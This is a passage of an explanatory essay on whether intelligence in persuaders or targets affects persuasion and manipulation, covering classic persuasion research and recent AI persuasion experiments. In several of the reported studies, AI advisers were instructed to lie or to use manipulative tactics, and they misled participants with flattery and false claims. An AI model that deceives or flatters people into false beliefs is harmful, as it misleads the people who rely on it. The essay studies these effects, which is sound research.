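# Does greater intelligence in the persuader or the target change how well manipulation works?

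## What is being asked and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication. Advertisers, campaigners, doctors and fraudsters all use it, and in the last few years AI chatbots have too. People often assume that a more intelligent persuader can change others' beliefs more or less at will, and that more intelligent people are harder to persuade. Public warnings that AI will become superhumanly persuasive often rest on the first assumption.

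The intelligence of the target (the person whom the persuader is trying to influence) matters somewhat, but it has opposing effects. A more intelligent listener takes in more of an argument, which gives the argument more chance to work, but is also better able to see what is wrong with it. Among human persuaders, intelligence seems to matter less than one would expect. The best AI systems now out-persuade expert humans in text conversations, apparently because they supply far more information in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for elite debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared.

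The question has three parts. Does the target's ability change how far a message moves them? Does the persuader's ability change it? Does the capability gap, the difference in general ability between persuader and target, have an effect beyond that of each party's own ability?

The gap between the persuader's ability and the target's can matter in its own right only if the relation between ability and persuasion is nonlinear, for instance if a persuader does best with listeners at some particular distance below. Suppose instead that the shift in belief is a + bP + cT, where P is the persuader's ability and T is the target's. Adding a term for the gap, g(P − T), changes nothing, because it gives a sum of the same form with g added to b and subtracted from c. Kulikowski and Ganzach (2024), in *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research*, cite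 a possible example of a nonlinear relation, in which followers thought best of leaders who were about 1.2 standard deviations more intelligent than the group's average, and less well of leaders further above it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation influences a target by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as different things. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with "rational persuasion", which relies on facts and sound reasons. The study's usage fits the broad definition of persuasion better. Coercion is neither persuasion nor manipulation, because it restricts the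 target's options.

Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. None of the three fits all ordinary cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, for example, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the victim will almost certainly notice them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as an unresolved difficulty.

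The distinction between persuasion and deception matters especially for intelligence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which applies these concepts to AI agents that try to steer other AI agents, points out that deception takes different skills from persuasion, namely working out what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. General ability might help more with those skills than with making an honest case, so a result about argument may not carry over to lying.

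Most of the evidence nevertheless concerns persuasion in the broad sense, partly because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, researchers cannot defensibly inflict real harm on participants. Studies also usually measure changes of opinion, which do not show whether a good reason or a trick caused them. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in all. In one condition, they told the AI to use manipulative tactics, but they still called their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because legitimate arguments could have contributed to it. How often the AI used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

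Persuasion experiments also contain false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked more than 466,000 claims that AI models had made while arguing about British politics and found that 19% were inaccurate. An inaccurate claim leaves the recipient misinformed even when it isn't a deception.

### Intelligence and its neighbours

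For people, intelligence here means general cognitive ability as measured by IQ-type tests. Psychologists often divide it into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, and crystallised intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge of the world. Intelligence and knowledge therefore overlap, and some intelligence tests partly measure what people know. But knowledge of the topic under discussion is separate. A gifted chemist may know nothing about pensions policy, and in a conversation about pensions that may matter more than their intelligence.

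Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys and engages in effortful thinking, with items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". It takes a few minutes to measure, much less time than an IQ test, but it correlates only weakly with intelligence. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) pooled the studies that had measured both intelligence and either need for cognition or a closely related trait. It found correlations of 0.18 with fluid intelligence, 0.26 with crystallised intelligence and 0.23 with general intelligence. The last of these means that the two measures share about 5% of their variation. Many clever people dislike hard thinking, so a finding about people with a high need for cognition is only weak evidence about intelligent people.

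For AI models, scale, post-training and benchmark ability need to be separated in a similar way. Scale covers a model's number of parameters (adjustable internal values) and the amount of training data, and researchers often summarise both as the amount of computation used in training. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a specialised persuader. Benchmark ability is the model's score on standard tests of, for example, coding or mathematics, and it is the closest of the three to what people mean by an intelligent machine.

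A model's persuasiveness can depend on its post-training as well as its scale. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation increased persuasion by 1.59 percentage points (pp) on a 0–100 scale of agreement. Two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in scale but with different post-training, differed by 3.50 pp. Benchmark scores for other skills can't replace direct measurements of persuasion. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that researchers understand AI's persuasive ability substantially less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

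### How to read an effect

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader or read a message, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group gives the same two ratings without the persuasion. It is needed because people rarely give the same number twice, and because just thinking about a topic can shift an opinion. The effect, in percentage points, is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The first rating lets researchers adjust for where each person started.

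In an invented example, everyone takes an intelligence test beforehand, ratings average 50 at the start, and individual ratings have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points.

| Half of the sample | Control group, final rating | Persuaded group, final rating | Effect | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower test scores | 51 | 59 | 8 pp | 0.32 |
| Higher test scores | 51 | 55 | 4 pp | 0.16 |
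| Everyone | 51 | 57 | 6 pp | 0.24 |

The average effect of 6 pp could mean that everybody moved a little, or that about one person in eight moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. The standardised difference, d, divides this effect by the spread of individual scores (6 / 25 = 0.24), which allows comparison between studies that used different scales.

A correlation, r, measures how closely two things are related on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. In this example, the correlation between having had the conversation and the final rating is about 0.12. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in final ratings that the conversation accounts for, which is a little over 1%, so nearly all the variation comes from something other than the persuader. This is normal for persuasion, and an effect of that size could still matter in a close election.

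Intelligence is a moderator here, meaning a characteristic that the size of the persuasive effect depends on. The moderation is 4 pp, the difference between the effects of 8 and 4 pp in the two halves. This difference does not show which half agreed more with the statement to begin with. More intelligent people might hold quite different opinions from everyone else and still be just as easy to persuade.

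Moderators are hard to detect, as the statistician Andrew Gelman shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The difference between the effects in two halves of a sample has twice the statistical uncertainty of the average effect, and it is usually smaller as well. If it is half as large, a study needs sixteen times as many people to detect it as reliably. In the invented example the difference is two thirds of the average effect, so the factor is nine. A study would need about 540 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 6 pp average effect, but about 4,900 for the same chance of detecting the 4 pp difference. With only 540 people, it would miss the difference roughly 85% of the time. Small studies that do find a moderator tend to overestimate it, because they reach statistical significance mainly when chance has inflated the estimate. In Gelman's own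 example, the significant estimates were more than three times too large on average. A small experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of intelligence, whether it reports no effect or a dramatic one.

The choice of control group and the timing of the second rating also affect how far results can be compared. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In Akbulut and colleagues' DeepMind study, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so its figures capture only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Timing matters even more, because participants usually give the second rating straight after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again a median of ten months later, an AI effect of 12.9 pp had shrunk to 1.9 pp.

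### Why a correlation is not enough

Random assignment shows that the conversation caused the 6 pp shift, but not that intelligence caused the difference between 8 and 4, because intelligence was not randomly assigned. The lower-scoring half might also know less about the topic or have had less schooling, and either could explain the difference. Starting opinions could too, since someone who already rates a statement at 95 has only five points left to move. Of the 14 characteristics of targets that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026, only two reliably changed the size of AI's lead over human persuaders: the target's starting opinion and their knowledge of the issue. The researchers suggest that room to move may partly explain the effect of starting opinion.

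Isolating the effect of intelligence is even harder for the persuader than for the target. Intelligent people may end up in positions where others listen to them, so their influence could come from the position. Kulikowski and Ganzach point out that causation can also run the other way, since complex work may itself improve cognitive functioning, and that cognitive ability overlaps with personality traits such as openness and emotional stability. A correlation between IQ and influence could reflect any of these. Researchers who study AI have an advantage because they can give models of different scale identical post-training and see what scale does by itself.

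The errors so far mostly make intelligence look more important than it is, but range restriction makes it look less important. Range restriction occurs when the people in a study differ less in some trait than the population does, which weakens any correlation with that trait. University students are the typical example, since few of them have low test scores. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* distinguishes direct restriction, where people were selected on the test itself, from indirect restriction, where they were selected on something related to it, such as school grades in university admissions.

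If IQ scores in a sample have half the spread they have in the population, a true correlation of 0.20 between IQ and resistance to persuasion will show up as about 0.10, and detecting it will take around four times as many people. Researchers can correct for this, in this case by doubling the observed figure, but a sample that represents the whole population is much better. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* objects that the correction needs accurate figures for the spread in both the sample and the population, which few of the original studies of job performance reported.

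The same caution applies to persuaders. Within each group of human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026, individuals differed very little in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp. Among the elite debaters, the estimated standard deviation was zero. This is weak evidence that talent hardly matters, because everyone in that group had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, so they varied little in debating skill. The comparison between groups covers a wider range of skill. Ordinary members of the public moved people by 4.7 pp and the debaters by 8.3 pp. But this 3.6 pp gap doesn't isolate the effect of ability, let alone intelligence, because the debaters also had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn much larger bonuses.

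## Intelligent listeners in the early persuasion studies and the 1992 meta-analysis

Research on whether ability protects people from persuasion goes back to the Second World War, when the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured how the US Army's films and radio programmes changed soldiers' opinions. Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the results in a 1949 book. One of their experiments, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), tested whether a persuader should mention the other side's arguments, and whether the answer depends on the listener's schooling.

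### A broadcast about the Pacific war

In early 1945 the Army worried that soldiers expected the war to end soon. Hovland's team prepared two versions of a radio commentary, both concluding that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version took 15 minutes and gave only the reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances involved and the size of the Japanese army. The two-sided version contained the same material plus four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority.

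Randomly chosen platoons heard one version, the other or neither. The analysis covered 625 men, who estimated the length of the war before and after in what they thought were routine surveys. The researchers took the percentage of men who raised their estimate by at least half a year and subtracted the percentage who lowered it by at least that much. They then subtracted the same figure for the control group.

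| Soldiers | One-sided version | Two-sided version |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school (all) | 46% | 31% |
| Did not finish, expected a short war | 44% | 51% |
| Did not finish, expected a long war | 64% | −3% |
| Finished high school (all) | 35% | 49% |
| Finished, expected a short war | 30% | 44% |
| Finished, expected a long war | 39% | 54% |

Schooling made little difference to how persuadable the men were. Averaged over the two versions, the high school graduates moved about as much as the others (42% against 39%). Schooling did affect which version worked better, and the usual summary is that two-sided messages work better on educated people and one-sided messages on everyone else. But this effect came mostly from one small group, the non-graduates who already expected a long war. About half of the men had not graduated and about a quarter expected a long war, so there were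 probably only about 30 such men per version. Hovland's team calculated that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in 100, though they also warned that results for the small subgroups were unstable. Among the men who expected a short war, whom the Army needed to persuade, the two-sided version did better at both levels of schooling.

Schooling is also only a rough proxy for intelligence, and was especially so in the 1940s, when it depended heavily on family income. Educated men may have reacted differently because they knew more, since a message that seems balanced can backfire when listeners know what it leaves out. Neither version mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, which was in the news at the time. Of the men who heard the two-sided version, 23% pointed out the omission, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided version,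 and this difference was larger among the better educated.

In the event, Japan surrendered about three months after victory in Europe. The men whom the broadcast persuaded had moved further from the truth.

### The search for a persuadable type

After the war, Hovland's group at Yale looked for a general trait of persuasibility, which would make someone easier to persuade whatever the topic, speaker or medium. Janis and Hovland (1959), in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, distinguish such a trait from those that matter only for certain messages. An insecure, hostile person, for example, might be receptive to propaganda against a minority but not to an advertisement for soap. Janis and Hovland suggest that one could write an equation for each kind of message, using a weighted sum of a person's traits to predict how far they will be persuaded. A general persuasibility trait would have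 a sizeable weight in every equation.

When Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley reviewed the evidence in their 1953 book *Communication and Persuasion*, they found little consistent relation between intelligence and opinion change. They suggested that good arguments should move intelligent people more, because they can follow the logic to its conclusion, while unsupported or illogical claims should move them less, because they are more critical. A set of studies that mixed both kinds of message could easily show no overall relation.

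The Yale group also divided persuasion into stages. A listener has to pay attention to a message, understand it and then accept it. An experiment by Hovland and Walter Weiss, also in Schramm's collection, shows that acceptance can vary a lot while understanding stays the same. They had Yale students read four short articles, and varied the name of the source while keeping the text identical. Some students read that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for example, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended every session. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly when the source was a trusted one and 82% when it was not, so they had learned about the same amount. But the net share of cases in which they moved towards the article's conclusion was 23% for trusted sources and only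 7% for distrusted ones. (The difference did not last. Four weeks later the figures were about 12% and 14%.)

### McGuire's model

In 1968 William McGuire, a psychologist who had trained at Yale, reduced the stages to two and proposed that intelligence affects them in opposite directions. Reception means taking in the message, which covers both attention and understanding. Yielding means accepting the message once one has taken it in. The probability that a message influences someone is then

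P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding).

More intelligent people are more likely to understand a message but less likely to accept it, because they are better at finding objections. Psychologists call this silent objecting "counterarguing". *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) proposed that competent speakers might persuade better because their listeners counterargue less, rather than because they take in more.

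The table below shows the model applied to three messages that differ only in difficulty. The numbers are invented, and yielding is the same for all three messages.

| Listener's ability | Yielding | Moderately hard message: reception → influence | Easy message: reception → influence | Very hard message: reception → influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.24 | 0.95 → 0.76 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
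| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.57 | 0.2 → 0.12 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.9 → 0.18 | 0.95 → 0.19 | 0.8 → 0.16 |

The moderately hard message influences people of middle ability most. From low to middle ability, reception doubles while yielding falls by a quarter, so influence rises by half. From middle to high ability, reception rises by half but yielding falls by two thirds, so influence halves. In general, influence rises with ability as long as reception grows by a larger factor than yielding shrinks.

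Nearly everyone takes in the easy message, so intelligence can only affect yielding, and influence falls steadily as intelligence rises. The very hard message has more influence on more intelligent people, because most people do not understand enough of it to be persuaded. If the model is right, intelligence cannot be a general persuasibility trait in Janis and Hovland's sense, because it would make people harder to persuade with some messages and easier to persuade with others.

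The model could also explain why studies disagree. With the moderately hard message, a researcher who compared people of low and middle ability would conclude that intelligence makes people easier to persuade. A researcher who compared people of middle and high ability would conclude that it makes them harder to persuade, and one who compared only low and high would find a fairly small difference. University students come mostly from the upper part of the range, so experiments on them would tend to find that more intelligent people are harder to persuade.

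### Can the model be wrong?

One objection is that a theory with two opposing effects can explain almost anything. If intelligent people are harder to persuade, their lower yielding must have outweighed their better reception, and if they are easier to persuade, the reverse must be true. The theory even allows people of middle ability to be the hardest to persuade. Suppose reception is 0.3, 0.35 and 0.9 for people of low, middle and high ability, and yielding is 0.8, 0.3 and 0.25. Influence, the product of the two, is then 0.24, 0.11 and 0.23. Reception still rises with intelligence and yielding still falls, as the theory requires.

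McGuire replied that the model predicts how the relation should change with the difficulty of the message. If a message is so simple that everybody takes it in, more intelligent people should be harder to persuade. As the message gets harder, this difference should shrink and eventually reverse. Researchers can also test comprehension separately instead of inferring reception from the amount of persuasion. This reply seems right, but it helps only if someone runs experiments that vary message difficulty and include people across the whole range of ability.

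The formula also assumes that people must understand a message before it can persuade them. Chaiken (1980) contrasts this kind of account with one in which people rely on simple rules, such as trusting an expert, and pay little attention to the arguments. For example, someone may accept a doctor's conclusion without following the explanation, so a message that is hard to understand can still persuade them.

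It is also unclear whether intelligence itself lowers yielding. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) quote the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people reject a message that conflicts with their views only if they know enough to notice the conflict. If so, a very intelligent person who knew nothing about the subject might accept the message as readily as anyone else.

### Eagly and Warren's experiment

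Alice Eagly and Rebecca Warren tested McGuire's prediction in *Intelligence, Comprehension, and Opinion Change* (1976). They measured participants' verbal intelligence and gave them persuasive messages that stated a conclusion either alone or with supporting arguments. A bare conclusion takes almost no effort to understand, so only yielding should matter, and more intelligent people should resist more. Arguments take some effort to follow, which should give the persuader a better chance with intelligent people.

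The results broadly fitted. More intelligent participants were harder to persuade with bare conclusions, but not when the message included arguments.

However, adding arguments to a message not only makes it harder to follow but also gives people reasons to agree. Intelligent participants may have changed their views because they wanted reasons and the new message supplied them, in which case the arguments increased their yielding as well as making reception matter more. A cleaner test would keep the arguments the same and vary only how hard they were to follow, for instance by changing the wording or adding background noise.

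### The 1992 meta-analysis

Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood's *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992) pooled the available studies that had measured people's intelligence or self-esteem and then recorded how far they yielded to influence. Some studies tested persuasion, where people receive a message arguing for a position. Others tested conformity, where people learn what others think and may go along with it. Rhodes and Wood found that people of lower intelligence were generally easier to influence. Small samples and selective publication may have exaggerated the difference, as they can for any moderator.

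An average can also hide differences between situations. For example, *Intelligence and opinion change through active participation* (Watts, 1977) compared people who wrote essays with people who only read messages. Watts predicted that verbal intelligence would help the essay writers change their own minds, but only if they had to improvise a lot.

An overall difference between people of lower and higher intelligence is a weak test of McGuire's curve, because it cannot show whether people in between are the easiest to persuade. Rhodes and Wood found such a curve for self-esteem, with people of moderate self-esteem more easily influenced than those at either end. McGuire's model can account for the overall result for intelligence if most of the messages were easy to follow.

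### What became of the finding

Textbooks have included fewer qualifications. 1cademy's *Intelligence and Persuasion*, a study note based on the OpenStax introductory psychology textbook, states flatly that less intelligent people are more easily persuaded. That may well be right for simple messages, but McGuire's model predicts the opposite for difficult ones.

No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced Rhodes and Wood's on this question. The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion built around how much people think about a message, helped shift researchers' attention largely from ability to motivation. *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, a mid-2000s handbook chapter by Briñol and Petty, lists about two dozen traits that affect persuasion. Their table starts with need for cognition and leaves out intelligence, partly because intelligence is an ability and they organised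 the table around motives.

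## Need for cognition, from experiments on weak arguments to wrong AI advisers

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model from the late 1970s. It starts with how much people think about a message, whereas McGuire's model starts with whether they take it in. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as careful thought about information that bears on the issue. In this model, the thoughts people have in response to a message change their minds, and understanding the message matters only indirectly.

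### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want correct opinions but cannot scrutinise every message they receive. The effect of a message therefore depends on people's motivation and ability to think about it. People think harder when a topic affects them personally, when they are responsible for a decision, or when they enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Someone who is distracted, knows nothing about the topic or can't follow the wording cannot weigh the arguments, however much they want to.

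A target with both motivation and ability takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. The target compares the arguments with what they already know and forms their own thoughts. Mostly favourable thoughts move them towards the message's conclusion, and mostly unfavourable ones can move them away from it. A target who lacks either motivation or ability takes the peripheral route and relies on a cue such as the speaker's expertise or likeability. If there is no cue, they keep their original opinion. The two routes are the ends of a continuum.

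Length can also be a cue. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest that people may learn from experience that strong messages tend to be long, and then apply the rule that "length implies strength". This would help any persuader who can produce a lot of text quickly.

The same text can persuade by either route. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advert that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. Smokers over fifty might judge what it says about health on its merits, while teenagers who don't smoke might just notice that there are a lot of reasons. Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions formed by the central route to last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counterarguments better.

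Intelligence belongs under ability in this scheme, though Petty and Cacioppo's examples are things like prior knowledge and freedom from distraction, not IQ. Ability has little effect without motivation, so a brilliant person who doesn't care about a local planning dispute may rely on the speaker's job title.

### The prediction about strong and weak arguments

Thinking harder about a message should make good arguments look better and bad ones look worse. So the model predicts that strong arguments persuade people with a high need for cognition more than they persuade other people, and that weak arguments persuade them less. It does not predict that these people are harder to persuade overall.

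In an invented example, a strong message moves people low in need for cognition by 6 pp and a weak one moves them by 4 pp, while people high in the trait move by 9 pp and 1 pp. Both groups move by 5 pp on average, so the trait would appear to make no difference in a study that ignored argument quality.

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested the prediction by giving students either strong or weak arguments for a proposed comprehensive exam. According to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, students high in need for cognition were more favourable to the exam when the arguments were strong, while those low in it were less sensitive to the difference. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion*, a 1986 follow-up by Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues, found that people high in the trait were also more likely to think about the message, as the model requires.

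Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the 1983 experiment with 2,365 participants at many universities. Strong arguments persuaded better than weak ones, with argument quality accounting for about 3% of the variation in responses, but this difference was not reliably larger among people with a high need for cognition. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

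Petty and Cacioppo objected to the design of the replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu ran a revised version and found the predicted pattern. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) reports a further test of their design, with 1,219 participants at nine sites. The pattern appeared again but was much weaker than Luttrell's team had found, accounting for only about 2% of the variation in opinions (with a plausible range from under 1% to about 5%). Need for cognition therefore probably changes which arguments persuade people, but only a little.

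A 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter pooled 134 effects and, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, broadly confirmed that argument quality matters more when people think more. But this prediction covers anything that makes people think harder, such as a topic that affects them personally, so the meta-analysis is only indirect evidence about need for cognition.

Researchers also disagree about whether there are two routes to persuasion. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue for one. On their view, a patient who trusts a doctor's title and a patient who reads the clinical trial are both reasoning from evidence, and the trial is just harder to use. People who like thinking should get more out of difficult evidence on either account, so the dispute matters less here than it might seem.

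### What makes an argument strong?

Petty and Cacioppo sorted their arguments by testing them beforehand. They had students think about a message and report their thoughts, and they called the message strong if those thoughts were mostly favourable. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation, criticises this definition and tries out one based on standards of good reasoning. The finding that strong arguments appeal to people who think about them may be circular, because the arguments were classed as strong for that reason.

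The reply is that the pretest only establishes how people respond when they think, so it leaves open whether people with a low need for cognition will respond less to the same difference in quality. The prediction that they will could have failed, and in *Many Labs 3* it did. On this view, argument quality is mainly a tool for measuring how much someone is thinking.

Petty and Cacioppo also point out that people want different kinds of information. In experiments by Snyder and DeBono, people who cared a lot about the impression they made were willing to pay more for products whose adverts sold an image, such as a couple drinking coffee by candlelight. Other people were willing to pay more when the advert described the flavour. A purely logical definition of a strong argument would not easily explain this difference.

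I think this reply saves the model, but it leaves a problem for anyone who hopes that careful thought protects people from manipulation.

A strong argument in this sense is one that seems good to its readers, so a false argument can be very strong. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) found that the standard materials mix up how strong an argument is with how positive its content is. For example, people may find the claim that an exam raises graduates' salaries more persuasive than the claim that it pleases former students because they like money, not because the evidence for it is better. A high need for cognition might therefore protect people from clumsy manipulation but leave them open to skilful manipulation.

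### Advisers that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with right answers, unlike whether a university should have a comprehensive exam, so the researchers could see whether people were moving towards the truth. They wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts. One asked whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). In a trial run, students got 47% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

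Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in text chats of up to five minutes, and answered those five again. In the first four chats, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth chat, it always disagreed with the participant.

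The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The AI was told to persuade the person to accept an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. The four experiments produced 3,563 conversations, and the table shows how often the adviser won the fifth conversation.

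| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each chat? | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI, unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI, participants confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. AI, participants confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. AI, confident participants | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
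| 4. Human, confident participants | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants saw the correct answer after each chat, they relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be chance. Even so, an adviser that had already been wrong four times talked 48% of the students out of a correct answer they had been about 95% confident in.

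Even feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, they still followed the adviser that was never right 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues would expect if they changed their answers at random. Participants rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but many followed it anyway. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them, and rated the two about equally likely.

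Part of the third experiment replaced the conversation with a hint, a single message stating which answer was correct. Hints persuaded people 17% of the time overall, compared with 42% for conversations. But with feedback, a good track record made hints more persuasive too (25% against 6%). Since a hint contains no arguments, people must have been using the record as a cue, much as the elaboration likelihood model describes. The cue was sensible, but only people who had seen the correct answers could use it.

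People trusted the AI from the start, though Jones and colleagues had expected it to earn trust gradually. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of first-round disagreements, while human advisers won 50%. Its messages were about four times as long as theirs, and 94% of the people who talked to it guessed that it was an AI. Human advisers gained little from having been right, possibly because their explanations were often poor even when their answers were correct. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

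Of the tactics the team examined, flattery stood out as associated with successful persuasion, especially in the adviser's opening message. Misleading statements were also associated with success, but using mathematics or scientific principles was not. This suggests that the AI did not succeed through the quality of its reasoning alone. However, the team did not assign the tactics at random, and an adviser may flatter people who already seem to be changing their minds.

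### When the truth had an advantage

If false claims were harder to argue for than true ones, that truth advantage would be a natural defence against manipulation. To look for one, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with the AI from the first and last rounds, leaving out cases where people could tell from its record whether it was right this time. The AI won 81% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one.

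Nearly all of this advantage came from confident participants. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Confidence mainly helped people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success against them fell from 82% to 60%, whereas for people who were wrong it fell only from 83% to 77%. The protection probably came from the knowledge that sometimes lay behind people's confidence, not from the confidence itself. Confidence was a poor guide to that knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

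Bare hints showed no truth advantage, even with confident participants, so the advantage seems to come from people testing a claim in conversation. The AI abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where it defended a true one. About half of these cases concerned a single puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The false answer, that the jar was half full on day 5, is hard to defend. Excluding all the conversations where the AI abandoned its position slightly weakened the overall truth advantage, to just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

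In the fourth experiment, human advisers won 65% of final rounds when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that better persuaders depend less on being right.

### Why enjoying thought might help more than expertise

In the first three experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion, which included a need for cognition scale. The adviser's success rate was about 3.9 pp lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. Of the ten traits on the questionnaire, this was the only one still significantly linked to persuasion after correcting for the number of traits tested. The link was clearly significant only for changes in confidence (p = 0.009), and fell just short of significance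 for changes of answer (p = 0.054).

Participants' ratings of their own expertise in physics, logic and probability did not predict how well they resisted persuasion. For probability, people who claimed more expertise were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people had to work through fluent, information-dense arguments to resist the AI, and that those low in need for cognition were less willing to make the effort. This is plausible, because knowing some physics doesn't help much in a five-minute chat if one doesn't stop to apply it.

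But the comparison probably understates the benefit of expertise. Self-ratings are a crude measure, and in this study higher ratings predicted only slightly better answers. The researchers also picked each person's five questions according to that person's answers and confidence, so that around half were questions the person had got wrong. This removed much of the benefit of knowing more, because someone who knew a lot of physics had to defend about as many mistakes as someone who knew very little. The results for confident, correct participants suggest that knowing the answer to a particular question did help.

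The finding also doesn't quite match the elaboration likelihood model's prediction. If people high in need for cognition respond more to the quality of arguments, they should have resisted false answers especially well and perhaps accepted true ones more readily. Jones and colleagues report a single average effect, adjusted for whether the adviser was right, so the trait may have made people more discerning or just more stubborn, which wouldn't help those whose first answer was wrong.

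Also, no group answered the questions twice without advice. Students who dislike thinking may have answered more carelessly and so changed their answers more often, regardless of the adviser. They had no financial reason to be careful. According to *Need for Cognition*, an Encyclopedia.com entry, people low in the trait can think as well and as much as anyone else when a situation clearly calls for it, so the difference might shrink in decisions that matter to them. The participants who took the questionnaire were all undergraduates at one American university, and the analysis was exploratory.

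The effect of need for cognition is modest. Someone one standard deviation above average would be about 8 percentage points less likely to give in than someone one standard deviation below. In the third experiment, showing people the correct answers cut the always-wrong adviser's success rate by 27 percentage points.

The implied effect of intelligence is even smaller, because intelligence correlates only weakly with need for cognition (0.23). If intelligence protected people only through need for cognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in intelligence would lower the adviser's success by about 0.9 percentage points (0.23 × 3.9). Intelligence might also protect people in other ways, but this experiment couldn't show that because it didn't test intelligence.

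### Advisers with a hidden motive

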